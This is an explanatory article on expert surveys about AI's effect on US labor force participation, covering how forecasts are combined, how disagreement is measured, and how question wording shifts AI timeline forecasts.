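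Fifteen economists expected rapid progress to bring annual growth of at least 5% by 2030. Their median forecast for participation in 2050 under rapid progress was 46.6%, compared with 58.0% for the other 44. Few in either group would give 55.0% as their own best guess.

In the rapid scenario, economists expected blue-collar jobs to shrink from 13% of the labor force to 8% by 2050 and white-collar jobs to stay near 20%. AI experts expected white-collar jobs to fall to 18%, and superforecasters expected them to fall to 16%. Economists also expected workers' share of national income to drop from 55% to 45%, with more going to owners of capital, yet they expected the median household's income, after inflation, to rise from about $81,000 to $100,000.

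The survey also collected conditional forecasts of the effects of policies. Economists estimated that, in the rapid scenario, a federal job guarantee would raise labor force participation in 2030 by two percentage points and a basic income of $1,000 a month would lower it by two. These forecasts are not endorsements, since only 13.7% of the economists supported the job guarantee.

### How much of the fall is due to AI?

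Participation would probably fall without AI, because the population is aging. To estimate AI's part, Karger and colleagues compared two of the economists' forecasts for 2050, starting from the actual rate of 62.0% in February 2026:

- In the rapid scenario, participation falls to 55.0%, a drop of 7.0 points.
- In the slow scenario, it falls to 59.2%, a drop of 2.8 points.
- The difference of 4.2 points, or 60% of the larger drop, is the part they attribute to AI.

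They call this "roughly half" in their abstract. With about 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, 4.2 points is about 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million "lost jobs". The figure counts people who have left the labor force, not jobs. If the economists' unemployment forecasts are included, about 12 million fewer people would have jobs in the rapid scenario than in the slow one.

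The result depends heavily on assuming that AI displaces hardly anyone in the slow scenario. In that scenario, AI already resolves most customer complaints and could still advance quickly after 2030. If economists allowed for such effects, AI's true share of the fall is larger than 60%. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes economic projections for the US Congress, expects participation to average 62.1% in the late 2040s, almost the same as today. Using that projection as the baseline would attribute nearly all of the seven-point fall to AI. But Karger and colleagues point out that worlds with rapid and slow AI progress would probably differ in other ways, so AI may not account for the whole gap.

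The 10 million figure also applies to a scenario that economists gave a 14% chance. Semafor's headline, *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026), omits that condition. The economists' unconditional forecast for 2050 is 58.3%, only 0.9 points, or about 2.4 million people, below their forecast for slow progress. The 2.4 million figure is the better estimate of how many people economists expect AI to take out of the labor force, because it accounts for their doubt that rapid progress will happen.

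### Checking that the forecasts fit together

People who type in dozens of numbers make mistakes, so Karger and colleagues ran seven coherence checks. Some flagged likely typing errors, such as an unemployment forecast above 30%. Others flagged odd patterns, such as participation that falls from the slow scenario to the moderate one and then rises in the rapid one. Because such a forecast might be deliberate, the organizers emailed the experts concerned and let them revise or keep their numbers. They did not contact members of the public.

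Only one check led them to discard answers. The three scenarios cover every possibility, so an unconditional forecast must lie between the lowest and highest conditional ones. Someone who forecasts 60%, 58% and 55% for the three scenarios cannot consistently forecast 62% overall. For participation in 2050, 60 of the 69 economists remained after this check, but only 258 of the 401 members of the public. The whole process changed the economists' results little, lowering their 2050 forecast for the rapid scenario from 55.5% to 55.0%.

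Another check multiplies each conditional forecast by the probability of its scenario and adds up the results. The sum should be close to the unconditional forecast. The organizers applied this check to individuals, but it is also informative for the economists as a group:

| Scenario | Average probability | Median participation forecast for 2050 | Probability × forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.386 | 59.2% | 22.9 |
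| Moderate | 0.474 | 57.0% | 27.0 |
| Rapid | 0.140 | 55.0% | 7.7 |
| Sum | 1.000 | | 57.6 |

The economists' actual unconditional forecast was 58.3%, 0.7 points higher. The threshold printed in the paper flags an answer only if the gap is more than five times the forecast. A forecast of 58.3% could never fail that test, so the formula is probably a misprint.

A gap of this size does not show that anyone was inconsistent, because the sum is exact for averages but not for medians, even when one person makes all the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster sees a 14% chance that participation collapses to 30% and otherwise expects about 60%. Her average is 55.8% (0.86 × 60 + 0.14 × 30), but her median is just under 60%, because the collapse is unlikely. An unconditional median can therefore show little sign of a collapse even when the forecaster takes the possibility seriously.

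Combining people creates a further gap. In this invented example, each economist's overall forecast follows exactly from the other numbers:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Participation without it | Participation with it | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | 10% | 60% | 40% | 58% |
| Greta | 10% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Hugo | 70% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Group | 30% (average) | 60% (median) | 50% (median) | 59% (median) |

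Applying the check to the bottom row gives 57% (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 50), two points below the group's actual median, even though all three are consistent. This happens because Hugo, who thinks rapid progress is likely, also thinks it is harmless. The real economists show a weak version of this pattern. Those who gave rapid progress an above-median probability expected participation of 56.0% in 2050 if it happened, compared with 54.3% among the rest, but the two groups' answers overlap a great deal.

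The 0.7-point difference between the stated and calculated forecasts is small compared with the 15-point range that the typical economist gave for 2050, but it matters for estimating AI's effect. Measured from the slow scenario, the stated forecast of 58.3% implies that AI lowers participation by 0.9 points, or about 2.4 million people. The calculated forecast of 57.6% implies 1.6 points, or about 4.4 million people. Estimates of AI's effect made by subtracting one median from another can therefore change a lot when either median changes slightly.

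### Why the forecasts stay close to past trends

Karger and colleagues studied the written explanations of the growth forecasts to find out why economists expected large advances in AI but little change in the economy. Many economists expected AI to spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did, with decades between a technology's arrival and its full effect on productivity. Others thought that trade wars, an aging population and lower immigration would offset some of the gains, or that shortages of power, chips and data centers would limit how much AI anyone could run.

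Another set of answers supports the first explanation. Economists estimated that generative AI would assist with 10.1% of working hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024. Even in the rapid scenario, where AI outperforms every freelance programmer and customer service agent, they estimated only 24.2%. For 2050, they expected 40.0% unconditionally and 62.0% in the rapid scenario. Most of the caution in the 2030 forecasts therefore seems to come from expecting slow adoption.

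To explain their participation forecasts, economists mostly weighed the jobs AI would take against the new ones that would appear. Many expected losses first and new jobs later. They also mentioned retirement, and workers who give up looking because their skills have become obsolete. One economist thought rapid progress might "make us so wealthy that people prefer leisure", so a low participation forecast is not always pessimistic.

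The explanations also include views that a median doesn't show. One superforecaster entered 0% as both the 10th and 50th percentile for 2050, expecting AI to have replaced human workers entirely. Another suggested that AI might lengthen lives so much that nobody could afford to retire, which would raise participation.

A common worry about surveys like this is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. Every respondent answered with a chart of past data on the screen. Karger and colleagues suggest anchoring as one possible reason why even their AI experts forecast less change than some people in the industry do.

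There is some evidence against a strong anchoring effect. Respondents saw the same past data when they answered for the rapid scenario, yet the economists forecast a participation rate that the United States has not had since the 1960s. Their unconditional forecast for 2050 is also almost four points below the CBO's projection. The written explanations include reasons for expecting continuity, and starting from past rates is sensible when change is usually slow. But people who are anchored still move away from the number they saw, only too little, and none of this evidence shows that the economists moved far enough. Hiding the chart from a random half of the respondents would have tested for anchoring.

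People disagree about anchoring because they disagree about which past is relevant. Economists who compare AI with electricity have good grounds for expecting decades of gradual change. But the rapid scenario assumes that AI does the work of managers and researchers as well as people for the same money, which electric motors never did. Someone who takes that difference seriously may think a participation rate of 55% twenty years later is much too high.

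The survey closed in February 2026, so its forecasts could not take account of anything AI systems have done since. That month, a separate standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, answered a shortened version. Its economists gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, twice the main survey's figure, but their forecast for participation in 2050 under rapid progress matched the main survey's at 55.0%.

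Karger and colleagues plan to track which group's predictions prove most accurate, so the survey included some short-range questions, including ones on the unemployment rate in March 2026 and economic growth over the year to the end of 2026. Accurate answers to those would show skill at forecasting the near future, which depends little on AI. The first real test of the participation forecasts will be the official figure for early 2030.

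## How are many forecasts combined, and how is disagreement measured?

For each question, Karger and colleagues used the median of dozens of economists' forecasts as the headline number. The median is the value with half of the forecasts above it and half below. Other ways of combining the same forecasts would have given different results, especially for how uncertain economists seem to be.

### Two ways to average a forecast

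A few extreme answers hardly move a median. If 37 of the 38 superforecasters had forecast a participation rate of 58% for 2050, the one who entered 0% would have lowered the group's average to 56.5% but left the median at 58%. Using the median therefore limits the effect of careless answers, but it also gives little weight to a forecaster who has noticed something the others missed.

Ranges are harder to combine than single numbers. Suppose Ines and Jonas each forecast the participation rate in 2050, with probabilities that follow a bell-shaped (normal) curve.

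| | 10th percentile | 50th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 58% | 60% | 62% |
| Jonas | 48% | 50% | 52% |
| Average of quantiles | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Average of probabilities | 48.7% | 55% | 61.3% |

Averaging quantiles means taking the mean of each column. Averaging probabilities means choosing a rate and averaging the chances the two forecasters give of a result below it. Jonas gives a 20% chance of a rate below 48.7%, and Ines gives almost no chance. The average is 10%, so 48.7% is the combined 10th percentile.

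Both rules give 55% as the middle value, but the 80% range is 4 points wide with averaged quantiles and 12.6 points wide with averaged probabilities. The second range is wider because averaging probabilities keeps the disagreement between Ines and Jonas, which averaging quantiles drops. The averaged quantiles imply an 80% chance of a rate between 53% and 57%, although Ines and Jonas each put that chance at only about 3%.

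Even so, averaging quantiles can predict better. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, showed that both methods always give the same mean, but averaging quantiles always gives a smaller variance. They then tested both on growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American survey. Averaging quantiles did better, whether the averaged probabilities were too confident or not confident enough. Averaging probabilities tends to widen the spread, as Taylor and Meng also point out, so if every forecaster's own range is about right, the combined range is too wide.

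Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, found the opposite problem across 49 studies of expert judgment: the averaged ranges were often too narrow. He tested whether outcomes fell inside these ranges as often as they should have, and rejected this in 28 studies at the 5% level and in 15 at the 0.1% level. The difference may come from the subject matter. Professional forecasters predict inflation repeatedly and see how they did, but nobody has practice predicting the labor market of 2050, so Cooke's warning seems more relevant to forecasts about AI and jobs.

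Karger and colleagues used both approaches. Their main results take the median of each percentile separately, which works much like averaging quantiles. Their pooled distribution averages probabilities, so it also shows disagreement. For economists' forecasts of participation, the two approaches give these ranges from the 10th to the 90th percentile:

| | Median of each percentile | Pooled distribution |
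|---|---|---|
| 2030, unconditional | 57.3–65.0% | 56.9–65.2% |
| 2030, rapid AI progress | 54.7–62.3% | 53.1–64.4% |
| 2050, rapid AI progress | 45.5–61.0% | 44.8–64.7% |

The choice of method hardly matters for the unconditional 2030 forecast, because the economists' ranges largely overlap. For 2050 under rapid progress, pooling widens the range from 15.5 points to almost 20. A government that cannot tell which economists are right should plan for the wider range.

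### What a median hides

These three invented groups of 11 economists all have a median forecast of 55%.

| Group | Forecasts of participation in 2050 (%) | Median | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 53, 54, 54, 54, 55, 55, 55, 56, 56, 56, 57 | 55 | 54–56 |
| Two camps | 46, 47, 47, 47, 48, 55, 59, 60, 60, 60, 61 | 55 | 47–60 |
| Even spread | 43, 45, 47, 50, 52, 55, 57, 59, 60, 62, 65 | 55 | 47–60 |

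The interquartile range covers the middle half of the answers. It is narrower for the group that agrees than for the other two, but it is the same width for the group split into two camps as for the one spread evenly. A histogram, which plots how many answers fall in each band, would show the camps as two peaks with a single economist between them.

The interquartile range of best guesses measures how much forecasters disagree, not how uncertain each one is. For 2030, the middle half of the economists' best guesses ran from 60.0% to 62.5%, a width of 2.5 points. That was narrower than the middle half of a typical economist's own forecast, which was about 4 points wide, judging by the 10th and 90th percentiles.

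Polls with fixed answers need another measure. Fuller and Geide-Stevenson (2014), in *Consensus Among Economists*, used an entropy index in their surveys of members of the American Economic Association. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares giving each of k possible answers, the index is

−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … ) / ln k

The index is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are evenly divided. Fuller and Geide-Stevenson concluded from 568 responses in 2011 that economists agreed more overall than in the earlier surveys. In a later round of these surveys, an index of 0.8 or less counted as one sign of consensus.

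Applying the formula to the Clark Center's confidence-weighted results shows what the index can and cannot detect.

| Statement | Agree / uncertain / disagree | Entropy index |
|---|---|---|
| Automation has not reduced US employment (2014) | 88 / 8 / 4 | 0.40 |
| Robots and AI are likely to raise long-term unemployment (2017) | 43 / 31 / 26 | 0.98 |
| AI will reduce many high-skilled workers' earnings potential (2026) | 51 / 36 / 13 | 0.89 |
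| AI will substantially raise unemployment (2026) | 9 / 66 / 25 | 0.76 |
| Invented: a profession split in half | 50 / 0 / 50 | 0.63 |

The panel's answers on AI and unemployment in May 2026 met the 0.8 threshold for consensus, but the consensus was that the answer is uncertain. The last row shows a more serious problem. The formula ignores which answers are opposites, so a profession split evenly between "agree" and "disagree" also passes. The later survey round added two more tests: a two-thirds majority, and a statistical check that the answers were not evenly divided among the options. Passing any two of the three tests counted as "substantial" consensus, and in a large survey a profession split in half would still pass two. An entropy index is therefore safe to use only alongside the share of respondents who chose each answer.

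### Do economists split into camps?

Economists have a reputation for belonging to schools, with free-market Chicago on one side and the more interventionist MIT and Harvard on the other. In *Views among Economists*, Gordon and Dahl (2013) looked for such camps in the Chicago panel's answers to 80 statements in 2011 and 2012. Only 6% of the answers opposed the majority side, and on 32 statements none did.

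Some panelists did dissent or answer "uncertain" more often than chance would explain. Camps require more than that, because the same people must dissent together. Gordon and Dahl tested for this in several ways:

- They calculated how closely each of the 820 possible pairs of panelists agreed, after allowing for how the whole panel had answered. The average correlation was only 0.083, and it was no higher for pairs from the same department or doctoral program.
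- They ran clustering methods, which sort people into groups with similar answers. These found no sizable camps, only weak signs of three or four individuals who differed from everyone else and from one another.
- For statements where views on inequality or market failure could matter, they marked the answer that traditional Chicago economics would favor. If some panelists consistently gave that answer and others consistently rejected it, the panel would have ideological camps. The answers looked just like those of a panel without camps (p = 0.70).

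Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy, in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, reanalyzed a survey of elite economists and reached a partly different conclusion. They found that economists' answers tend to line up along an ideological dimension, and that their positions on it are related to their departments and political leanings. They call this pattern "alignment", as distinct from consensus or a split into separate factions. A panel's answers can line up this way without forming clusters, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

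More importantly for AI, Gordon and Dahl also found that the share of "uncertain" answers was about 25 points lower on statements with a large academic literature than on statements with none, and opposition to the majority was 8 points lower. Disagreement was greatest over whether fracking would significantly boost American exports, a new topic without an obvious partisan divide. AI's effect on jobs in 2035 is a similar topic, because little direct evidence exists yet. The large "uncertain" vote of May 2026 is what one would expect from a panel that isn't split into camps and has little research to draw on.

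### Is the disagreement about AI or about its effects?

Tom Cunningham of METR argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly share the same economics and differ over how capable AI will become: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics" (quoted by Karger and colleagues). If he is right, better tests of AI systems would settle much of the argument about jobs. Otherwise, economists could still disagree about employment even if they agreed on what AI will be able to do in 2030.

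Karger and colleagues tested his claim by splitting up the variance of the forecasts. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Call the outcome Y and its overall mean m, and suppose that scenario s has probability pₛ, mean mₛ and variance Vₛ. The distance from Y to the overall mean has two parts:

Y − m = (Y − mₛ) + (mₛ − m)

Within a scenario, the first part averages zero, so when both sides are squared and averaged the cross-term disappears. What remains is Vₛ + (mₛ − m)². Averaging over the scenarios gives the law of total variance:

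Variance of Y = sum of pₛVₛ + sum of pₛ(mₛ − m)²

The first sum is the variance within scenarios, and the second is the variance between them. Repeating the step for forecasters splits each sum in two, making four parts.

Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters of economic growth in 2030.

| | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth with rapid progress (mean, standard deviation) | Growth otherwise (mean, standard deviation) |
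|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0%, 0.9 | 2.0%, 0.6 |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0%, 0.9 | 2.4%, 0.6 |

The calculation runs as follows:

1. The average chance of rapid progress is 25%. A supplies four-fifths of that probability, so mean growth with rapid progress is 0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 7.6%. Without it, the mean is 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24%.
2. The overall mean is 0.25 × 7.6 + 0.75 × 2.24 = 3.58%.
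3. The variance between scenarios is 0.25 × (7.6 − 3.58)² + 0.75 × (2.24 − 3.58)² = 5.39.
4. The forecasters' own uncertainty within scenarios contributes 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47.
5. Their disagreement within scenarios contributes 0.25 × (0.8 × 0.2 × 2.0²) + 0.75 × (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4²) = 0.19.

The total is 6.05, of which 89% lies between scenarios. Most of that 89% comes from A and B each being unsure which scenario will happen, rather than from disagreement between them. The table separates the two, and also gives the real result for participation in 2050 for economists and AI experts combined.

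| Source of variance | A and B | Real experts |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 7.8% | 44.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 3.1% | 51.5% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78.4% | 3.4% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 10.7% | 0.4% |

Cunningham would be right about A and B, because their disagreement about AI progress matters more than three times as much as their disagreement about its effects. Among the real experts, disagreement about outcomes within scenarios is more than 100 times as large as disagreement about which scenario will happen. Disagreement within scenarios accounts for 62% of the variance among AI experts, 40% among economists and 25% among superforecasters.

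The between-scenario share is small because experts expect rapid progress to change participation only a little compared with their uncertainty within each scenario. With two scenarios, the variance between them equals p(1 − p) times the squared gap between their means, where p is the probability of rapid progress. For a probability of 14% and a gap of 4 points, this is 0.14 × 0.86 × 4² = 1.9, or roughly 4% of the experts' total variance of about 47.

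### How far the method decides the answer

The scenario definitions probably make disagreement about AI look smaller than it is. "Rapid" has no upper limit, so one respondent may picture AI that barely qualifies and another something far beyond it. If their job forecasts differ as a result, the method counts this as disagreement about economics. "Slow" has no lower limit, because the question asks only which scenario fits best, so it also covers a world in which AI stalls. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, which criticized a sister survey with the same kind of question, objected that respondents could not reject all three scenarios.

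The problem is worse for the 2050 forecasts, because the scenarios end in 2030. Two people who expect the same AI in 2030 but very different AI in 2045 would appear to disagree only about AI's effects. The 2030 forecasts largely avoid this problem, and in them disagreement within scenarios is also much larger than disagreement about which scenario will happen (13.7% of the variance versus 0.2%).

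The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, although economists disagree most about the chance of slow progress. The middle half of their answers runs from 17% to 60%, compared with 7% to 20% for rapid progress. Merging the two scenarios probably matters little for participation, because the economists' median forecasts for 2050 differ by only 2.2 points between them, which can add at most 1.2 to a variance of about 45.

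Respondents gave three percentiles, so Karger and colleagues had to fit a curve through them to calculate a variance. They used a normal curve for growth and a beta curve, which stays between 0% and 100%, for participation. Neither curve can recover a small chance of an extreme outcome that the percentiles leave out. For example, a 5% chance that participation falls to 30% instead of staying near 60% would hardly change the three percentiles, but it would add 0.05 × 0.95 × 30² ≈ 43 to the variance, nearly as much as the economists' entire total. *Estimating macroeconomic uncertainty and discord using info-metrics*, a study of professional forecasters, found that different measures of uncertainty and disagreement gave similar results except when forecasts were far from normal. Forecasts of radical change are the most likely to be far from normal.

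Karger and colleagues excluded some forecasts from the calculation. Respondents gave ranges only for the unconditional and rapid cases, so the researchers had to infer the variance for slow or moderate progress by subtraction. When this produced a negative variance, which is impossible, they removed the forecast. For participation in 2050, this excluded 24% of the AI experts' forecasts and 8% of the economists'.

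These exclusions were probably not random. Consider an expert who gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to lower participation by 10 points. Uncertainty about the scenario alone produces a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 × 10² = 24, so the unconditional forecast needs a standard deviation of at least 4.9 points. If the expert entered a narrower range, the forecast would be excluded. The rule therefore tends to remove people who consider rapid progress both likely and important, and their answers would have raised the between-scenario share.

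Most of these problems bias the result against Cunningham's claim, but they would have to be very large for the claim to hold for this group. The gap in participation between the scenarios is about 4 points. If the experts' probabilities for rapid progress stayed the same, that gap would have to be more than 40 points for disagreement about progress to matter as much as disagreement within scenarios.

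Karger and colleagues also go too far when they attribute the disagreement to "different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI systems". Of the 51.5% that comes from disagreement within scenarios, 42.7 points arise under slow or moderate progress and only 8.8 under rapid progress, partly because experts think rapid progress is unlikely. After correcting for that, experts disagree almost as much about participation rates in 2050 without rapid progress as with it (the standard deviation of their expected rates is about five points in either case). Some of the dispute may therefore concern retirement, immigration or education instead of AI.

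Cunningham may still be right about the most prominent voices in the debate. Karger and colleagues concede that their sample may not include the most extreme views in the AI industry. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) contrasts Daron Acemoglu's projection that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years with scenarios by Anton Korinek in which the economy grows by up to 18% a year. The first source of the gap it lists is disagreement over which jobs AI can automate. But Korinek's figure applies only to a particular scenario, so it does not show that his expectations differ that much from Acemoglu's.

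### Why 69 economists can count as three

A large panel is reassuring because individual errors tend to cancel out, but shared errors do not. Suppose that each forecaster's error has variance σ² and that any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of n forecasts then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For independent forecasters it would be σ²/n, so the panel is only as accurate as a smaller number of independent ones:

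Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 69 economists whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent forecasts is 69/21.4, or about 3. Inviting more economists would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, however large the panel is. Replacing half of the 69 with people whose errors were unrelated to the economists' errors would roughly double the effective number, to about 6.

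The 0.3 is an illustration, because nobody can measure errors in forecasts for 2050 yet. Putting Gordon and Dahl's 0.083 into the formula gives about 10 independent opinions for a panel of 69. That is probably too high, because their figure measures similarity after allowing for the panel's overall view. If the overall view is wrong, nearly everyone errs in the same direction. This could happen if economists all compare AI with electricity.

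The effective number matters for judging whether a forecast is likely to be accurate, but not for finding out what economists believe. In a survey of beliefs, 69 randomly chosen economists are 69 observations, even if they think alike.

Giving more weight to people who have been accurate before can also improve a combined forecast. Cooke's comparison included such weights. Nobody has a long enough record on AI and jobs yet. The closest substitute is the superforecasters' record on other subjects. But their median forecast for participation in 2050 was almost the same as the economists', so giving them extra weight would barely change the result.

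Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts submit forecasts anonymously, the organizer sends back a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and everyone may revise their own forecast before the next round. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the exchange of reasons can correct mistakes. But experts may also move toward the group's forecast simply because others hold it. If Ines lowers her forecast from 60% to 57% and Jonas raises his from 50% to 53% after seeing only each other's numbers, their disagreement shrinks from ten percentage points to four, although neither has learned anything new about the labor market.

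## How much does the wording of a question change the answer?

Different wordings of nearly the same question have moved AI researchers' forecasts by decades. The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different versions. Random assignment makes large groups similar, so a wide gap between their answers must come from the questions.

### Every task or every occupation

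AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of AI since 2016. Its October 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had recently published at one of six leading conferences and journals (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). The organizers asked 1,714 of them when machines would be able to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", and asked another 774 the same question about every occupation. They told both groups to ignore work such as jury duty, where being human is an advantage, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

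In all three published surveys, the forecast date for occupations was much later than the date for tasks. It should have been no later, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
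| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues got the year 2047 by fitting a curve to each person's answers, averaging the probabilities for each year, and finding the year in which the average reached 50%. Many reports call 2047 the median forecast, but it is not the median of the respondents' answers.

The researchers say they do not know what causes the gap, but they point to two other differences between the versions. Only the task version told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Only the occupation version began by asking when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked respondents to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could replace. The most common category of answers was computing and mathematics, which includes the respondents' own work.

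Fear of disruption probably explains little of the gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of automating every task within 40 years but only a 10% chance of automating every occupation within 50. For disruption alone to turn 50% into 10%, respondents would have to think disruption at least 80% likely (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1). A more plausible explanation is that respondents thought about surgeons first, which brought difficult cases to mind.

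Some respondents may also have misread the question. In an earlier preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested that people might associate occupations, but not tasks, with physical work, or might answer about adoption despite the instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, makes the second mistake when it states that the occupation estimate requires "economic deployment" as well as capability. Adamczewski also found that the answers about occupations for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. Respondents may have read the question in two different ways, or they may actually disagree.

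Random assignment shows that the occupation version as a whole produced later dates, but not which part of it did. To find out, AI Impacts could ask a third group about all occupations without the introductory questions.

Adamczewski found that the task result has received far more coverage than the occupation result, although the occupation question is closer to what most people want to know about jobs. He recommends combining the two, which in his analysis gives a 50% chance by 2073. It is better to publish both results, because a single date hides how much the answer depends on the question. All these dates reflect opinion in 2023. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon".

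### A year or a probability

The 2023 survey contained a second experiment. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. These are the median answers Adamczewski reports, each from a different group of people:

| | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
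|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 years | 30% |
| Every occupation | 70 years | 2% |

The two columns should match for tasks. If the typical researcher thinks there is a 50% chance within 20 years, the typical probability given for the next 20 years should be 50%, not 30%. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to all the answers and put the 50% point 17 years away for people who gave years and 34 years away for people who gave probabilities.

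The same thing happened with single occupations. Researchers asked for probabilities gave a median chance of 50% that machines would be able to replace retail salespeople by 2043. When others were asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% answered 2043 or earlier.

The format may make some opinions easier to express. A researcher who doubts that full automation will ever be possible can enter 0% three times. To express the same doubt in years, she has to type something like "never", which Grace and colleagues converted to 100 million years. They did not know which format was more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

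Karger and colleagues asked economists to forecast the participation rate in 2030 and 2050. If they had asked when participation would fall below 55%, the same economists might have seemed to expect faster change.

Comparisons over time are safer, as long as the wording stays the same. The task date moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, when the question was identical. Even the format that produced later dates gave 34 years in 2023, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

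Some wording changes make no visible difference. When AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, it added an example about reducing bias to its definition of that research for some respondents, and their answers were about the same as everyone else's. Researchers can't reliably predict which changes will matter, so AI Impacts tests new questions by asking people to think aloud as they answer.

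### The name attached to a statement

A famous name can also change how economists judge a statement. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to rate the same 15 statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They randomly varied whether economists saw a mainstream source, a less mainstream one, or none. For one statement, the two named sources were the economist Friedrich Hayek and Sigmund Freud. Respondents did not know that some of the attributions were false.

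| Source shown | Average agreement | Difference from mainstream source |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 3.6 | – |
| Less mainstream | 3.3 | −0.26 (22% of a standard deviation) |
| None | 3.2 | −0.41 (35% of a standard deviation) |

A drop of 0.26 is equivalent to about a quarter of the economists moving down one step, for example from "agree" to "neutral". Yet 82% of the economists said people should judge an argument only by its substance.

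The result for statements without a source is harder to interpret, because Javdani and Chang told the respondents in that group beforehand that they had left out the names so that people would judge the content alone. This may have made those respondents more critical, so part of the 0.41 may come from the instruction. The comparison between the two kinds of source does not have this problem.

A busy reader may sensibly trust a source with a good record, so relying on a source is not necessarily a bias. Javdani and Chang reply that a source's real credibility should not depend on the reader's politics. Replacing a mainstream source with a less mainstream one lowered agreement by 5% of a standard deviation among economists on the far left and by 36% among those on the far right. The less mainstream sources were often further left, which fits their explanation of political bias. But economists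 on the right may have read left-wing scholars and sincerely judged them less reliable. Either way, the ratings measured opinions of both the source and the statement.

Asking economists whether they agree with a famous person's remark is therefore a poor way to find out what they think about jobs. If a pollster asks, "Do you agree with Dario Amodei that AI could push unemployment to 10–20%?", some economists may say no because they distrust AI executives, and others may say yes because they assume he knows what is coming. The simplest way to avoid both reactions is to leave out the name. The experiment included no AI executives, so it can't show which reaction would be stronger. Its effects may also be larger than those in a typical poll, because Javdani and Chang deliberately chose complex statements that were open to interpretation.

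Weighting votes by confidence would probably not correct for the source's effect on economists' answers, because Javdani and Chang (2019) report in a working-paper version that changing or removing the source did not affect how confident economists said they were. Polling only labor economists would probably not remove the effect either, because it was similar for experts and non-experts in the relevant field.

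### Answer formats and question order

Most experiments on answer formats have used the general public. Experts may be harder to sway, but they face the same formats.

**Agree or disagree.** Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. In the 1970s the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one group of Americans whether individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% agreed. About 57% of a similar group agreed with the opposite statement. The Clark Center could check for this tendency by giving a random half of its panel the statement that AI will *not* substantially raise unemployment. Or it could avoid the problem by asking how AI will affect unemployment and offering answers from "lower it substantially" to "raise it substantially".

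**"Don't know."** Schuman and Presser also found that offering a "no opinion" answer typically raised the share of people who said they had no opinion by about 20 percentage points. Without that option, many people pick an answer that sounds moderate. In a survey about jobs, that could be "no net change", which then looks like a forecast of stability. The Clark Center's separate options for "uncertain" and "no opinion" help prevent this.

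The order of questions can change the answers. In a 1948 experiment, about 36% of Americans said the United States should admit communist reporters. The figure was 73% among those first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, because refusing then seemed unfair. The AI Impacts surveys may contain a similar effect. *Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017) reports that in the 2016 survey, people asked directly when machines could do all tasks gave a median of 40 years for a 50% chance. Those asked about particular occupations and then all occupations gave a median of 90 years. But the final question also differed, so order may explain only part of the 50-year gap.

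**Two questions in one.** A double-barreled question asks about two things but accepts only one answer. The Clark Center's 2017 statement about "robots and artificial intelligence" is an example. Suppose 60% of a panel expect AI to raise unemployment and 50% expect robots to do so. The share expecting both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, and the share expecting at least one from 60% to 100%. A single vote on "robots and AI" can't show whether panelists meant both or at least one, but votes on two separate statements would show what they expect of each.

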